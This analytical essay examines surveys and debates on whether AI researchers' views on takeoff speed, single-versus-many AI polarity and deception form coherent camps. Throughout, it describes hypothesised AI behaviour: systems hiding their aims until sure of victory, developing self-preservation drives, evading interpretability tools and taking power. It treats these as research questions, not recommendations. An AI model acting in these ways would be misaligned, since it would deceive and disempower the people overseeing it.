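Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. He then drew a network linking each pair of statements whose correlation was 0.25 or more, with a p-value below 0.05. A correlation of 0.25 is modest, because one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other. But with 111 respondents, two unrelated statements would show a correlation that large less than 1% of the time, so most of the links are probably real.

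Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn off any that misbehave, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner. Field defines AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent think that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

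He concludes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints". The network doesn't support this, because it links statements by their correlations, which can arise whether or not experts fall into distinct groups.

Suppose a hundred experts are spread evenly from wholly unconcerned to deeply concerned, and each rates every statement according to their place on that scale. "We can always just turn off our AIs" and "catastrophic risks are overstated" will correlate positively, since the unconcerned agree with both. The two statements about drives and catastrophe will also correlate positively, since the concerned agree with both. Correlations between the first pair and the second will be negative. Field's rule, as he words it, links statements only when their correlation is positive and at least 0.25. It would therefore produce two separate clusters of statements just because some are worded for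 concern and others against it, even though there is no gap between the experts themselves.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis to look for groups of respondents with similar patterns of answers about the risks and benefits of AI among 2,352 AI scientists. The largest profile, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% were ambiguous, 21% positive and 10% sceptical. Latent profile analysis can also divide a continuous range of views into segments, so these profiles may not be separate groups. But if the field were divided into enthusiasts and worriers, the largest profile would be unlikely to combine high risks with high benefits.

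### Where the professions differ

Field's averages by profession, taken before respondents read anything, are more informative than the network:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, with welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
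| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
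| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first column, for safety researchers, comes from very few people. Field's percentages for the professions match 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others, a total of 86 rather than 111. Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, as it would be if seven safety researchers had rated the statements.

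A sample of seven is enough to show that this group and the academics differ on whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The seven ratings add up to 9, and the lowest possible total is 7, so at least five of the seven people strongly disagreed that we can. The academics' average was close to the middle of the scale.

On whether self-preservation drives will emerge, safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35. Given the spread of answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.5 to 1.2, so the professions may agree, or safety researchers may believe more strongly, by a whole point, that these drives will emerge. Field's claim that support for AI moral patienthood is similar across the professions has the same weakness, because safety researchers averaged a full point higher than academics on that question.

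If the results are taken at face value, the professions are far apart on how soon AGI might matter, how serious the risks are and whether people could stop a misbehaving system. They are closer on whether AI will have goals and drives of its own, the premise of the usual arguments about deception. Many academics apparently expect AI to want to preserve itself but don't conclude that we would be unable to switch it off.

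None of the nine statements measures beliefs about takeoff speed, polarity or deception, though. An AI could have a strong drive to survive without hiding it. "AGI is too far away" is about when human-level AI arrives, and people who agree on the date can disagree about what happens in the following month. The off-switch statement is closest to the packages, but members of both alleged camps would reject it. Those who expect a sudden takeoff would say that a superintelligence won't show its bad behaviour until it is impossible to switch off, while those who expect gradual loss of control would say that by then thousands of firms will depend on the systems and nobody will be willing to switch them off. The safety researchers were nearly unanimous, but they could still disagree deeply about takeoff and polarity.

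One of Field's respondents did contrast the packages. Asked in a free-form question for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, this person named the idea that it comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that accumulate slowly, such as false news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

### Familiarity and the reading experiment

Field thinks much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the literature. He asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. People more familiar with this term tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that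 we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

The handful of safety researchers could account for most of the −0.23 correlation. They rate the statement 1.7 points lower than academics do. If they are also two steps more familiar with the term on Field's five-step scale, and familiarity has a standard deviation of 1.2, these differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference to opinions within either group. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI catastrophe have a reason to read about it. Familiarity with the terms also partly reflects which intellectual community someone comes from. Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition", which 77% of respondents had at most heard of, for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, and someone could have thought hard about AI risk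 for years without needing the term.

An experiment avoids these problems because chance decides who reads what. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked for ratings of the same nine statements before and after. The texts were:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on the difficulty of giving AI the right objectives
- part of Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an influential warning mostly about other technologies
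- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress in the near future
- a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline

Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most plausible. After reading, they were slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the contrasting texts had similar effects.

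Field takes this resistance as support for coherent and robust worldviews. If he were right, it would matter a lot here, since people who don't respond to arguments probably formed their beliefs some other way. But only 87 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual ratings typically change by about 0.8 points between the two rounds, an experiment of this size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.7 points between a text and the baseline. To produce a difference that large, a reading of under five minutes would have had to close about two fifths of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated. Few people would expect that of a good argument, especially when some respondents had certainly met it before. More than a fifth of the sample had also dropped out by this point, and people who found the subject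 silly may have been the most likely to leave.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Much larger surveys cover AI researchers in general. AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, inviting people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the latest round, which appeared in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

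AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) includes a question about something close to takeoff speed. One version presents the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within less than five years. Of the 299 people who received this version, 9% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly right, 20% likely, 24% about as likely as not, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely. The answers don't dip in the middle, as they would if the field were split into two camps. However, the question is too broad to separate the camps' packages of beliefs. Yudkowsky and Christiano could give the same answer, because the argument covers both a takeoff of six weeks and one of four years.

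The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. By the end of 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18%. AI Impacts also asked which scenarios over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio.hu reports that 46% said powerful AI with badly set goals did, and 83% said the same of AI that makes false information easier to spread.

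No survey item is exactly about deception. Rose-Hulman's *Thousand Authors*, a set of course slides on the 2023 survey, lists two related traits among those that respondents least expected of future AI: taking actions to attain power, and being trustworthy when explaining its own actions. If that is right, the typical respondent expected AI to explain itself unreliably but not to seek power, though an unreliable explanation may be a mistake rather than deception.

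AI Impacts' summaries of the two rounds don't compare each person's answer on rapid progress with their answers on extinction or power-seeking. The survey's design makes some of these comparisons hard. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that the survey could cover more topics. If two questions each went to a tenth of the 2,778 people, only about 28 would have answered both.

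The extinction question is the exception, because nearly everyone answered some version of it. About 280 people in 2023 should therefore have answered both that question and the one about the feedback loop, which is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.17. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so it would take little work to test whether beliefs about speed and risk are correlated among AI researchers at large.

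One published result links answers from the same person, and it shows that people often hold both good and bad expectations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Confident optimists and confident pessimists were both rare, as AI Impacts also emphasised when it announced the results.

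AI Impacts has compared some groups by workplace and training. In 2023, the median risk estimate was at least 5% in each group it compared, including people in industry, people in academia, and those who had studied as undergraduates in the United States, Europe or Asia. The groups may still differ above that minimum, but individual answers varied so much that employer type is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reuses the answers of 1,321 of these researchers as a benchmark and reports that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If two equally large groups differed by 5 points on average, group membership would account for about 1% of the variance.

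Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than others did, and their median risk estimate was higher. This is a correlation between group averages, so it needn't hold within any one region. The two averages also moved together between 2023 and 2024, when the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2047 to 2042 and the median risk estimate doubled. But a general change in mood after a year of impressive products would produce both shifts even if no individual inferred one from the other.

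The surveys also bear on Field's idea that unfamiliarity leads to scepticism. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The comparison is rough, because many people give round numbers like 5% and a median can stay the same when other answers change. But it weakens the case that sceptics are mostly people who haven't considered the question.

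AI risk researchers are a small minority in this sample. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had given those social impacts "a great deal" of thought, and AI Impacts treats this as a rough ceiling on the share who work on existential risk. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2024 what worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk and 11% named malicious use. Finding a link between views on speed and risk in this population, or finding none, would therefore be weak evidence about researchers who have spent years on both.

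Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, according to Portfolio.hu, because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. Comparing industry with academia groups the researchers from these companies who are still on the list with engineers at every other technology firm.

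## Researchers' answers to the same list of claims

Most surveys of the field publish one summary figure per question, so they can't show whether beliefs cluster. If half of all researchers expect a fast takeoff and half expect a single dominant AI, these could be the same people or two groups with no overlap. To tell these cases apart, we need each person's answers to both questions. The questions also have to be separate, unlike the combined scenarios in the 2020 survey.

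In five exercises since 2020, researchers or forum readers have responded to lists of separate claims. The earliest is a set of forecasting questions that a user called Amandango posted on LessWrong in November 2020. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy wrote a report in 2021 that breaks the case for AI catastrophe into six premises, and twelve reviewers put their own probabilities on them. In 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated 43 of Yudkowsky's arguments and published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Bensinger (2023), in *AI Views Snapshots*, posted a chart for people to fill in with their own probabilities. The most recent exercise is a set of polls from the summer of 2026 by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. The results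 are in CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*

| Exercise | Takeoff speed | Polarity | Deception | Can readers follow one person's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amandango | Yes | Yes | Only in a question that a reader added | Yes, by username |
| Carlsmith's reviewers | Only in comments | Only in comments | Indirectly | Yes, with some gaps |
| *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | No |
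| Bensinger | Partly | No | No | Yes, if the person posted a chart |
| CaML | No | No | Indirectly | No |

None of the five sources has all the data needed to test whether these beliefs cluster by camp. The DeepMind team covered takeoff, polarity and deception best, but it published its ratings without showing which researcher gave each one.

### Eight researchers on one team

Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" sets out 43 numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. The eight DeepMind researchers rated each one on a scale from agree to disagree, with "mostly agree", "unclear" and "mostly disagree" in between. They also left anonymous comments, though not on every claim. Their write-up lists the claims with the most agreement, the most disagreement and the most controversy within the team. These are the ones closest to takeoff, polarity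 and deception:

| Claim, shortened | Nearest variable | The team's summary | Ratings attached to comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating at a highly intelligent level is a drastic shift (#12) | Takeoff | In none of the lists | 1 mostly disagree |
| Many alignment problems won't appear at safe levels of capability (#13) | Takeoff | Controversial | 1 mostly agree, 1 not sure, 1 mostly disagree |
| Fast capability gains are likely, and may break many safety assumptions at once (#15) | Takeoff | Controversial | 1 agree, 2 mostly agree, 1 unclear |
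| Once capabilities generalise far, they go further than alignment does (#21) | Takeoff | Controversial | 1 agree, 1 mostly agree |
| Someone must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops others from building a deadly one (#6) | Polarity | Most disagreement | 1 mostly agree, 2 unclear, 2 disagree |
| Humans can't take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences (#34) | Polarity | In none of the lists | 1 unclear |
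| Several sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one (#35) | Polarity | Controversial | 1 agree, 1 unclear |
| Training on a simple goal doesn't produce a system that pursues that goal (#16) | Deception | Most agreement | 1 unclear |
| Training against bad thoughts that we can read also favours thoughts that we can't (#27) | Deception | In none of the lists | 1 agree, 1 mostly agree, 1 not sure |
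| Behaviour can't reveal what an AI might want to hide (#31) | Deception | In none of the lists | 3 agree, 1 unclear |

The eight researchers all worked on the same safety team at DeepMind, but they disagreed about takeoff. One expected both AI development and the wider world to become "very crazy very fast" once AI reached roughly human level. Another thought fast gains were unlikely, but agreed that they would break safety assumptions if they came. The team's list of questions behind its most controversial ratings included whether capabilities would increase smoothly, and whether AI would become useful for alignment research before or after it became capable of advanced deception.

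The ratings also suggest that researchers can worry about hidden aims without believing in fast takeoff. Nearly everyone seems to have accepted #16, the claim that a trained system may end up with goals its makers didn't intend. The team split over #15, about fast gains, so some of those who doubted fast gains must have accepted #16. That fits Christiano's gradual scenarios better than it fits the popular contrast between the camps. But an unintended goal isn't enough for deception, since the system also has to hide it.

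The polarity ratings are harder to interpret because claim #6 is mainly about strategy, and the team disliked it for that reason. They agreed that someone has to end the period of acute risk, but not that a few people would do it in one sudden, unilateral move. One member wrote that most of the world would probably oppose building a very ambitious AGI, and that a better use of AI would be to help people bring in stronger restrictions. This person clearly rejects Yudkowsky's plan for a good outcome, but it's unclear from the comment whether they would expect one winner or many if the restrictions failed.

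The published tables don't show which researcher gave which rating. The team sorted each row from agree to disagree, so the third column contains the third most favourable rating of each claim, which may come from a different person every time. Readers could easily mistake the columns for individual researchers, and would then always find the highest correlation that the ratings allow. Suppose two claims each received two ratings of agree, two of mostly agree, two of unclear, one of mostly disagree and one of disagree. The columns would give a correlation of exactly 1, but the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to 1.

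Even the unsorted ratings would have needed careful interpretation. Members often agreed with a claim but thought it mattered less for the overall risk than Yudkowsky did, and many of these answers ended up in the middle of the scale. On #15, for example, one person mostly agreed but added that "fast" need not mean "discontinuous". Some people rated Yudkowsky's original text, while others rated a summary of one or two sentences. Every claim also came from one author, so the ratings measure how much of his case each person accepted. A researcher who rejected half of it might hold the gradual package or neither package.

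About a year later, the organiser had not rerun the survey but thought the team's overall pattern of agreement probably still held, perhaps with some movement towards disagreement. By then deception seemed to be lagging slightly behind AI's usefulness for alignment research, though the organiser thought this could change. The organiser had hoped that other groups would rate the same list, but apparently none did, although a few people asked for the template. Ratings from other groups would have let us compare disagreement within employers with disagreement between them. The organiser also wanted any future version to have two ratings per claim, one for whether it is true and one for what it implies about risk.

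### The 2026 polls

CaML's polls are the most recent of the five exercises. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) put a first set of questions to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 June, and *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) followed with a second set on 30 July. A panel of researchers had already answered the second set in private, except for one question that only forum readers saw. One copy of CaML's invitation says the panel had 15 members, but the published results name 14, including Scott Alexander. Forum readers cast 1,444 votes on the 15 questions, or about 96 per question.

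Most of the second set is about animal welfare, AI consciousness, and risks of suffering on an enormous scale. No question is about takeoff or polarity. The only question about deception is whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a model is computing internally. Among forum readers, 84% agreed that they will. The panel was close to evenly divided, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

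This question is about what happens if an AI is deceptive, so someone who thinks AI systems will almost never deceive their overseers could still agree that a rare deceptive one would get past the tools. One panellist thought this would happen only if developers put strong pressure on the model during training or gave it a lot of control over training. Another expected an arms race between AI and the tools. Neither comment shows how likely the panellist thought deception was.

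The panel's answers had a standard deviation of 2.6. An even split between −5 and +5 would have given a standard deviation of 5, so there weren't two blocs at opposite extremes. Milder blocs are still possible, as in the 2020 survey, but CaML published only the average and standard deviation, not how each panellist answered across the list. One respondent asked for a question on moral realism and a way to filter the other results by it. Looking for packages of beliefs would require the same kind of filter.

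The panel is also an unusual sample of the field. CaML accepted a reader's point that about five of the fourteen panelists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, and that at least two others were unusually focused on suffering. Another reader, Vasco, said that his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on how CaML defined the terms. Opposite answers can therefore come from different readings of the terms rather than different beliefs.

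### Forecasts with names attached

Amandango's 2020 post comes closest to having the right questions in the right format. One question was whether a single AGI, or a single project, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Another used Christiano's test of takeoff speed, which is based on how quickly world output doubles. Readers clicked on a probability, and the page showed which users had chosen which probabilities. Matching usernames across the two questions would give a correlation between speed and polarity without having to untangle combined scenarios. But the respondents were whichever LessWrong users chose to click, and many of them may not have been researchers.

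The wording of the takeoff question also caused trouble. It originally asked when the growth rate of world output would double, which would happen if growth went from 0.5% a year to 1%. Amandango added a corrected question after a reader noticed the problem, but people had already answered the first one.

Two further questions, using the same test, were about the chance of an existential catastrophe if takeoff is slow and if it is fast. The answers show whether a person thinks speed matters, which a correlation across people can't show. Someone who gives 40% for a slow takeoff and 80% for a fast one treats speed as a reason to worry. Someone who gives 50% for both does not, even if they belong to a group whose members tend to be both worried and confident of a fast takeoff.

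The answers also have to fit together:

chance of catastrophe = (chance of slow takeoff × chance of catastrophe if slow) + (chance of fast takeoff × chance of catastrophe if fast)

One reader found that three of his four answers implied 47.6% for the remaining one, which he had intuitively put at 41%. Gaps of this size would add some noise to any correlation. Another reader objected that the equation leaves out the outcome he considered most likely, that AI would kill everyone before output could double at either rate. People who expect the most sudden takeoffs may therefore have had the most difficulty answering the questions about speed.

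A different reader added questions about deception. One was whether, before AGI, people would catch an AI pretending to be aligned after it had killed someone or nearly done so. The reader listed several reasons for answering no, including that AI systems might have no incentive to deceive, or that takeoff might be so fast that no AI would ever be both clever enough to try deception and clumsy enough to get caught. People could therefore give a low probability whether they were sure that AI will deceive us or sure that it won't. If people who expected a fast takeoff gave low answers, they might look less worried about deception.

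Bensinger published his chart in December 2023 because he was tired of online arguments about whether someone belonged to the "Rightthink Tribe, or the Wrongthink Tribe". He wanted people to give probabilities for concrete claims instead. Many of the claims concern "STEM+ AI", or AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. People posted their completed charts under their own names or usernames, and one reader made a spreadsheet to store and compare them.

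The claim closest to takeoff speed is that the first AI to reach this level will disempower humanity within three months. A reader complained that this mixes whether takeoff is fast with whether the AI is misaligned. Another respondent gave the claim less than 1%, partly because he thought society couldn't change so quickly and partly because he thought alignment was very easy. Someone who agreed with him about alignment but expected a six-week takeoff would have to give the same answer.

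A separate claim is that AI will disempower humanity within ten years of reaching that level. The three-month claim implies this one, so a consistent person can't give the three-month claim a higher probability. That alone produces a correlation. If people's ten-year answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each person's three-month answer were a random fraction of their ten-year answer, the correlation would be about 0.65, even if nobody inferred anything about risk from the speed of takeoff.

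The chart has no claim about polarity or deception. Its claim about whether AI could disempower humanity within ten years covers AI systems acting "individually or collectively", so people who expect one dominant system and people who expect thousands can give the same answer. Even answers to simple claims can be misread. Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, said that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but not by 2100, which one reader took for a contradiction. Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much that AI would no longer be better than them.

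### Carlsmith's reviewers

Carlsmith's report, "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?", multiplies the probabilities of six premises. All six concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the previous ones are true:

- Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced skills that makes plans and understands its strategic position.
- Incentives: people have strong reasons to build it.
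- Alignment difficulty: aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive enough to deploy.
- High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, for example, more than $1 trillion of damage.
- Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

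*Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, gives Carlsmith's total as roughly 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. When he announced the work in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he called his views "rough, unstable" and stressed that they were his own, not Open Philanthropy's.

Two of the twelve reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both put the total risk at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace gave 10% to timelines and 95% to high-impact failures, while the engineer gave 90% to timelines and 10% to high-impact failures. Wallace thought capable systems of this kind were unlikely to exist by 2070. The engineer thought they probably would, but that early warnings would let people correct the problems before they became serious. Bensinger's 2021 survey asked only for overall risk, so it would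 have recorded the two as agreeing.

None of the premises is directly about takeoff or polarity. The disempowerment premise counts the power-seeking of all AI systems "in aggregate", so it covers many AIs as well as a single dominant one. Two reviewers did raise these variables, and both fit the stereotypes, though that doesn't show that the other ten do. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a total of 0.5%. He thought that, barring a sudden takeoff or long-lasting, correlated deception, misaligned AI would be fairly easy to correct, partly because power would be spread among many actors. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a total of more than 77%. Carlsmith's summary of his review mentions possible background disagreements about how easily one AI could gain a decisive advantage and how plausible a sudden takeoff was.

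The most relevant pair of premises is alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Alignment difficulty is related to deception, because it involves systems that look acceptable but aren't. Disempowerment depends partly on takeoff speed, because people need time to respond. Ten of the twelve reviewers gave a separate figure for both. Ranking each set of answers from lowest (1) to highest (10), with tied answers sharing a rank, gives:

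| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty | Rank | Disempowerment | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 2 | 30% | 3 |
| Wallace | 30% | 3 | 75% | 7 |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 4 | 20% | 2 |
| Tarsney | 50% | 5 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Levinstein | 65% | 6 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Nanda | 70% | 7 | 64% | 6 |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 8.5 | 95% | 10 |
| Lifland | 75% | 8.5 | 80% | 8 |
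| Anonymous engineer | 80% | 10 | 90% | 9 |

A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, and one extreme answer affects it less than it would affect an ordinary correlation. If *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks and *n* is the number of people,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Wallace's ranks differ by 4, which adds 16 to the sum of squared rank differences, and the other nine reviewers add 12. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 28) / 990, or about 0.83. With ten people, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.63 less than 5% of the time, so the relationship is probably real. Its size is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.96. Soares didn't answer the premises in the same form, but his figures imply at least 95% for both. Including him would raise the correlation to about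 0.87.

The correlation is strong, but there are no obvious camps. The answers are spread along the whole scale, and the largest gap between neighboring answers is 15 percentage points on alignment difficulty and 20 on disempowerment. With ten people, though, a real gap could easily go unnoticed, or an apparent one could be due to chance.

The result also depends on which premises we compare. Among the same ten reviewers, the correlation between alignment difficulty and high-impact failures is only 0.10, and the correlation between high-impact failures and disempowerment is 0.37. If general pessimism explained all the answers, these correlations should have been higher too. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment may have something in common that high-impact failures lack, but six premises give fifteen pairs, and with only ten reviewers, at least one pair will probably correlate strongly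 by chance.

The format could have created some of the correlation. Kokotajlo and Soares both worried that multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes a catastrophe look less likely than it is. A reviewer with that worry might raise several answers to bring the product closer to what they believe, which would make answers about unrelated premises correlate.

### The same premises outside the field

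Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about the same premises. Most of them came from outside the field. Among the 20 who gave figures for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, expecting alignment to be hard was only weakly correlated with expecting humanity to lose power (rank correlation 0.24, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.2 to 0.6).

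AI risk researchers may learn to connect these two beliefs, whether from good arguments or from each other. The reviewers and the superforecasters differ by slightly more than chance would usually produce, but this is weak support because alignment difficulty and disempowerment are the reviewers' most strongly correlated pair of those compared here. Another possible explanation is that many of the superforecasters' answers are close to zero. Nine of the 21 gave disempowerment 5% or less, and among answers that low, the difference between 0.5% and 4% can move someone several places in the ranking without reflecting much disagreement.

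The superforecasters' group figures don't fit a general scale from optimism to pessimism either. By May 2023, after they had discussed the questions, they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether aligned AI would be hard to build, with a median of 58% to his 40%. But they were much more optimistic that people could cope with the failures, with a median of 5% for disempowerment to his 40%.

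People may not believe what their own answers imply. One superforecaster's six probabilities multiply to about 0.4%, but this person put the overall risk at 15%. Either some of the six answers were wrong, or the person thought most of the danger came from routes that the premises left out. Either way, the six answers are an unreliable guide to this person's view of AI catastrophe.

### How many people it would take

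Samples this small can detect only very strong correlations. To reach the usual 5% significance threshold, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 with eight people, the size of the DeepMind group, or about 0.58 with twelve, the number of Carlsmith's reviewers. If the true correlation between two beliefs is 0.3, a study of twelve people has only about a one in six chance of detecting it, and any significant result would overestimate it, at about 0.58 or higher.

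A survey needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Testing all 903 pairs of Yudkowsky's 43 claims would also produce about 45 false positives at the 5% threshold if none of the beliefs were related. A researcher testing whether beliefs cluster would therefore have to choose the pairs in advance.

A sample of 85 is attainable. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers. A survey of similar size could ask everyone one question each about takeoff speed, polarity and deception, and publish the answers under random numbers instead of names. That would keep each person's answers together and, at least in a sample this large, protect respondents about as well as sorting the rows.

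## Positions taken in debates, 2008 to 2026

Surveys rarely record why people hold their beliefs. People in debates have to give reasons, so we can see whether someone reached a view about polarity by reasoning from a view about takeoff, and whether that reasoning is sound. But debates involve too few people for a useful correlation, and those people usually take part because they disagree.

Three exchanges deal with this most directly. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, and MIRI published their posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive rise in an AI's ability. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed takeoff speeds in a long text chat. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt replied at length to a post on "foom and doom" by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI. Greenblatt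 works at Redwood Research, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are scheming against their users.

### What ten people have said

The table below records what people said they expected and what they said would follow under some condition. Conditional entries state the condition. Explaining a scenario doesn't count as expecting it. For example, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, an undated workshop talk, Christiano mentions that Rohin Shah of DeepMind had presented deceptive alignment at the same workshop. Shah has no row because presenting the idea doesn't show how likely he thinks it is.

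Polarity refers to who ends up with decisive power, regardless of how many laboratories were in the race. Flattering a user to get a better rating doesn't count as deception. A blank cell means that the listed statement doesn't settle the question, though the person may have answered it elsewhere.

Two sources differ in kind from the three exchanges. Bryan Caplan, an economist outside AI research, went through a list of Yudkowsky's claims one at a time on Econlib (2016). In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from an anonymous group in a chat room.

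| Person | Source and date | Takeoff | Polarity | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Debate with Hanson, 2008 | Fast, though two years would be enough for his argument | One system | |
| Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky and Christiano and Yudkowsky, both 2021 | Fast, with little economic effect beforehand | One AI, perhaps after several developers have built AGI | AI hides its aims until it is very sure of success |
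| Hanson | Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Gradual | Many | |
| Bostrom | *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Probably fast | One, if takeoff is fast | AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win |
| Caplan | Econlib, 2016 | Doubts that it will be fast | | AI could hide its aims until nearly certain of victory |
| Christiano | *What failure looks like*, 2019 | Gradual | Many | Systems look harmless until people can't recover |
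| Christiano | Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021 | Gradual, with AI's impact at first taking about a year to double | Many, because heavy investment makes it hard to pull ahead | |
| Christiano | Christiano, undated | Gradual, with AI in use almost everywhere first | Many | Systems behave well until they could take over together |
| Kokotajlo | *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, 2019 | | One winner is possible even if takeoff is slow | |
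| Aschenbrenner | Review of Carlsmith's report, 2021 | | Many | |
| Ngo | Conference paper, 2024 | | | AI could learn to deceive and appear aligned when it isn't |
| Byrnes | Post on "foom and doom", 2025 | Fast | One system, built by a small team | |
| Greenblatt | Comment on Byrnes's post, 2025 | Six months to a few years, perhaps a decade | | |

Only three people have an entry for all three variables. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit the sudden package. Christiano fits the gradual package on takeoff and polarity, but he expects the kind of deception that people associate with the sudden package.

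Five people have an entry for deception, and all five think it could happen. Four of them also have an entry for takeoff: Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a fast one, while Caplan and Christiano expect a slower one. Because all of them agree on deception, these entries can't show whether views on deception and takeoff are correlated. Some of the agreement may arise because people who think deception is unlikely have little reason to bring it up in a debate about something else. Hanson, for instance, has no entry for deception, so his view is unknown here.

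The table mostly records past views. Only Byrnes and Greenblatt have entries from 2025, and nobody has one from 2026. Hanson's row does not describe his response to the AI systems of the last few years.

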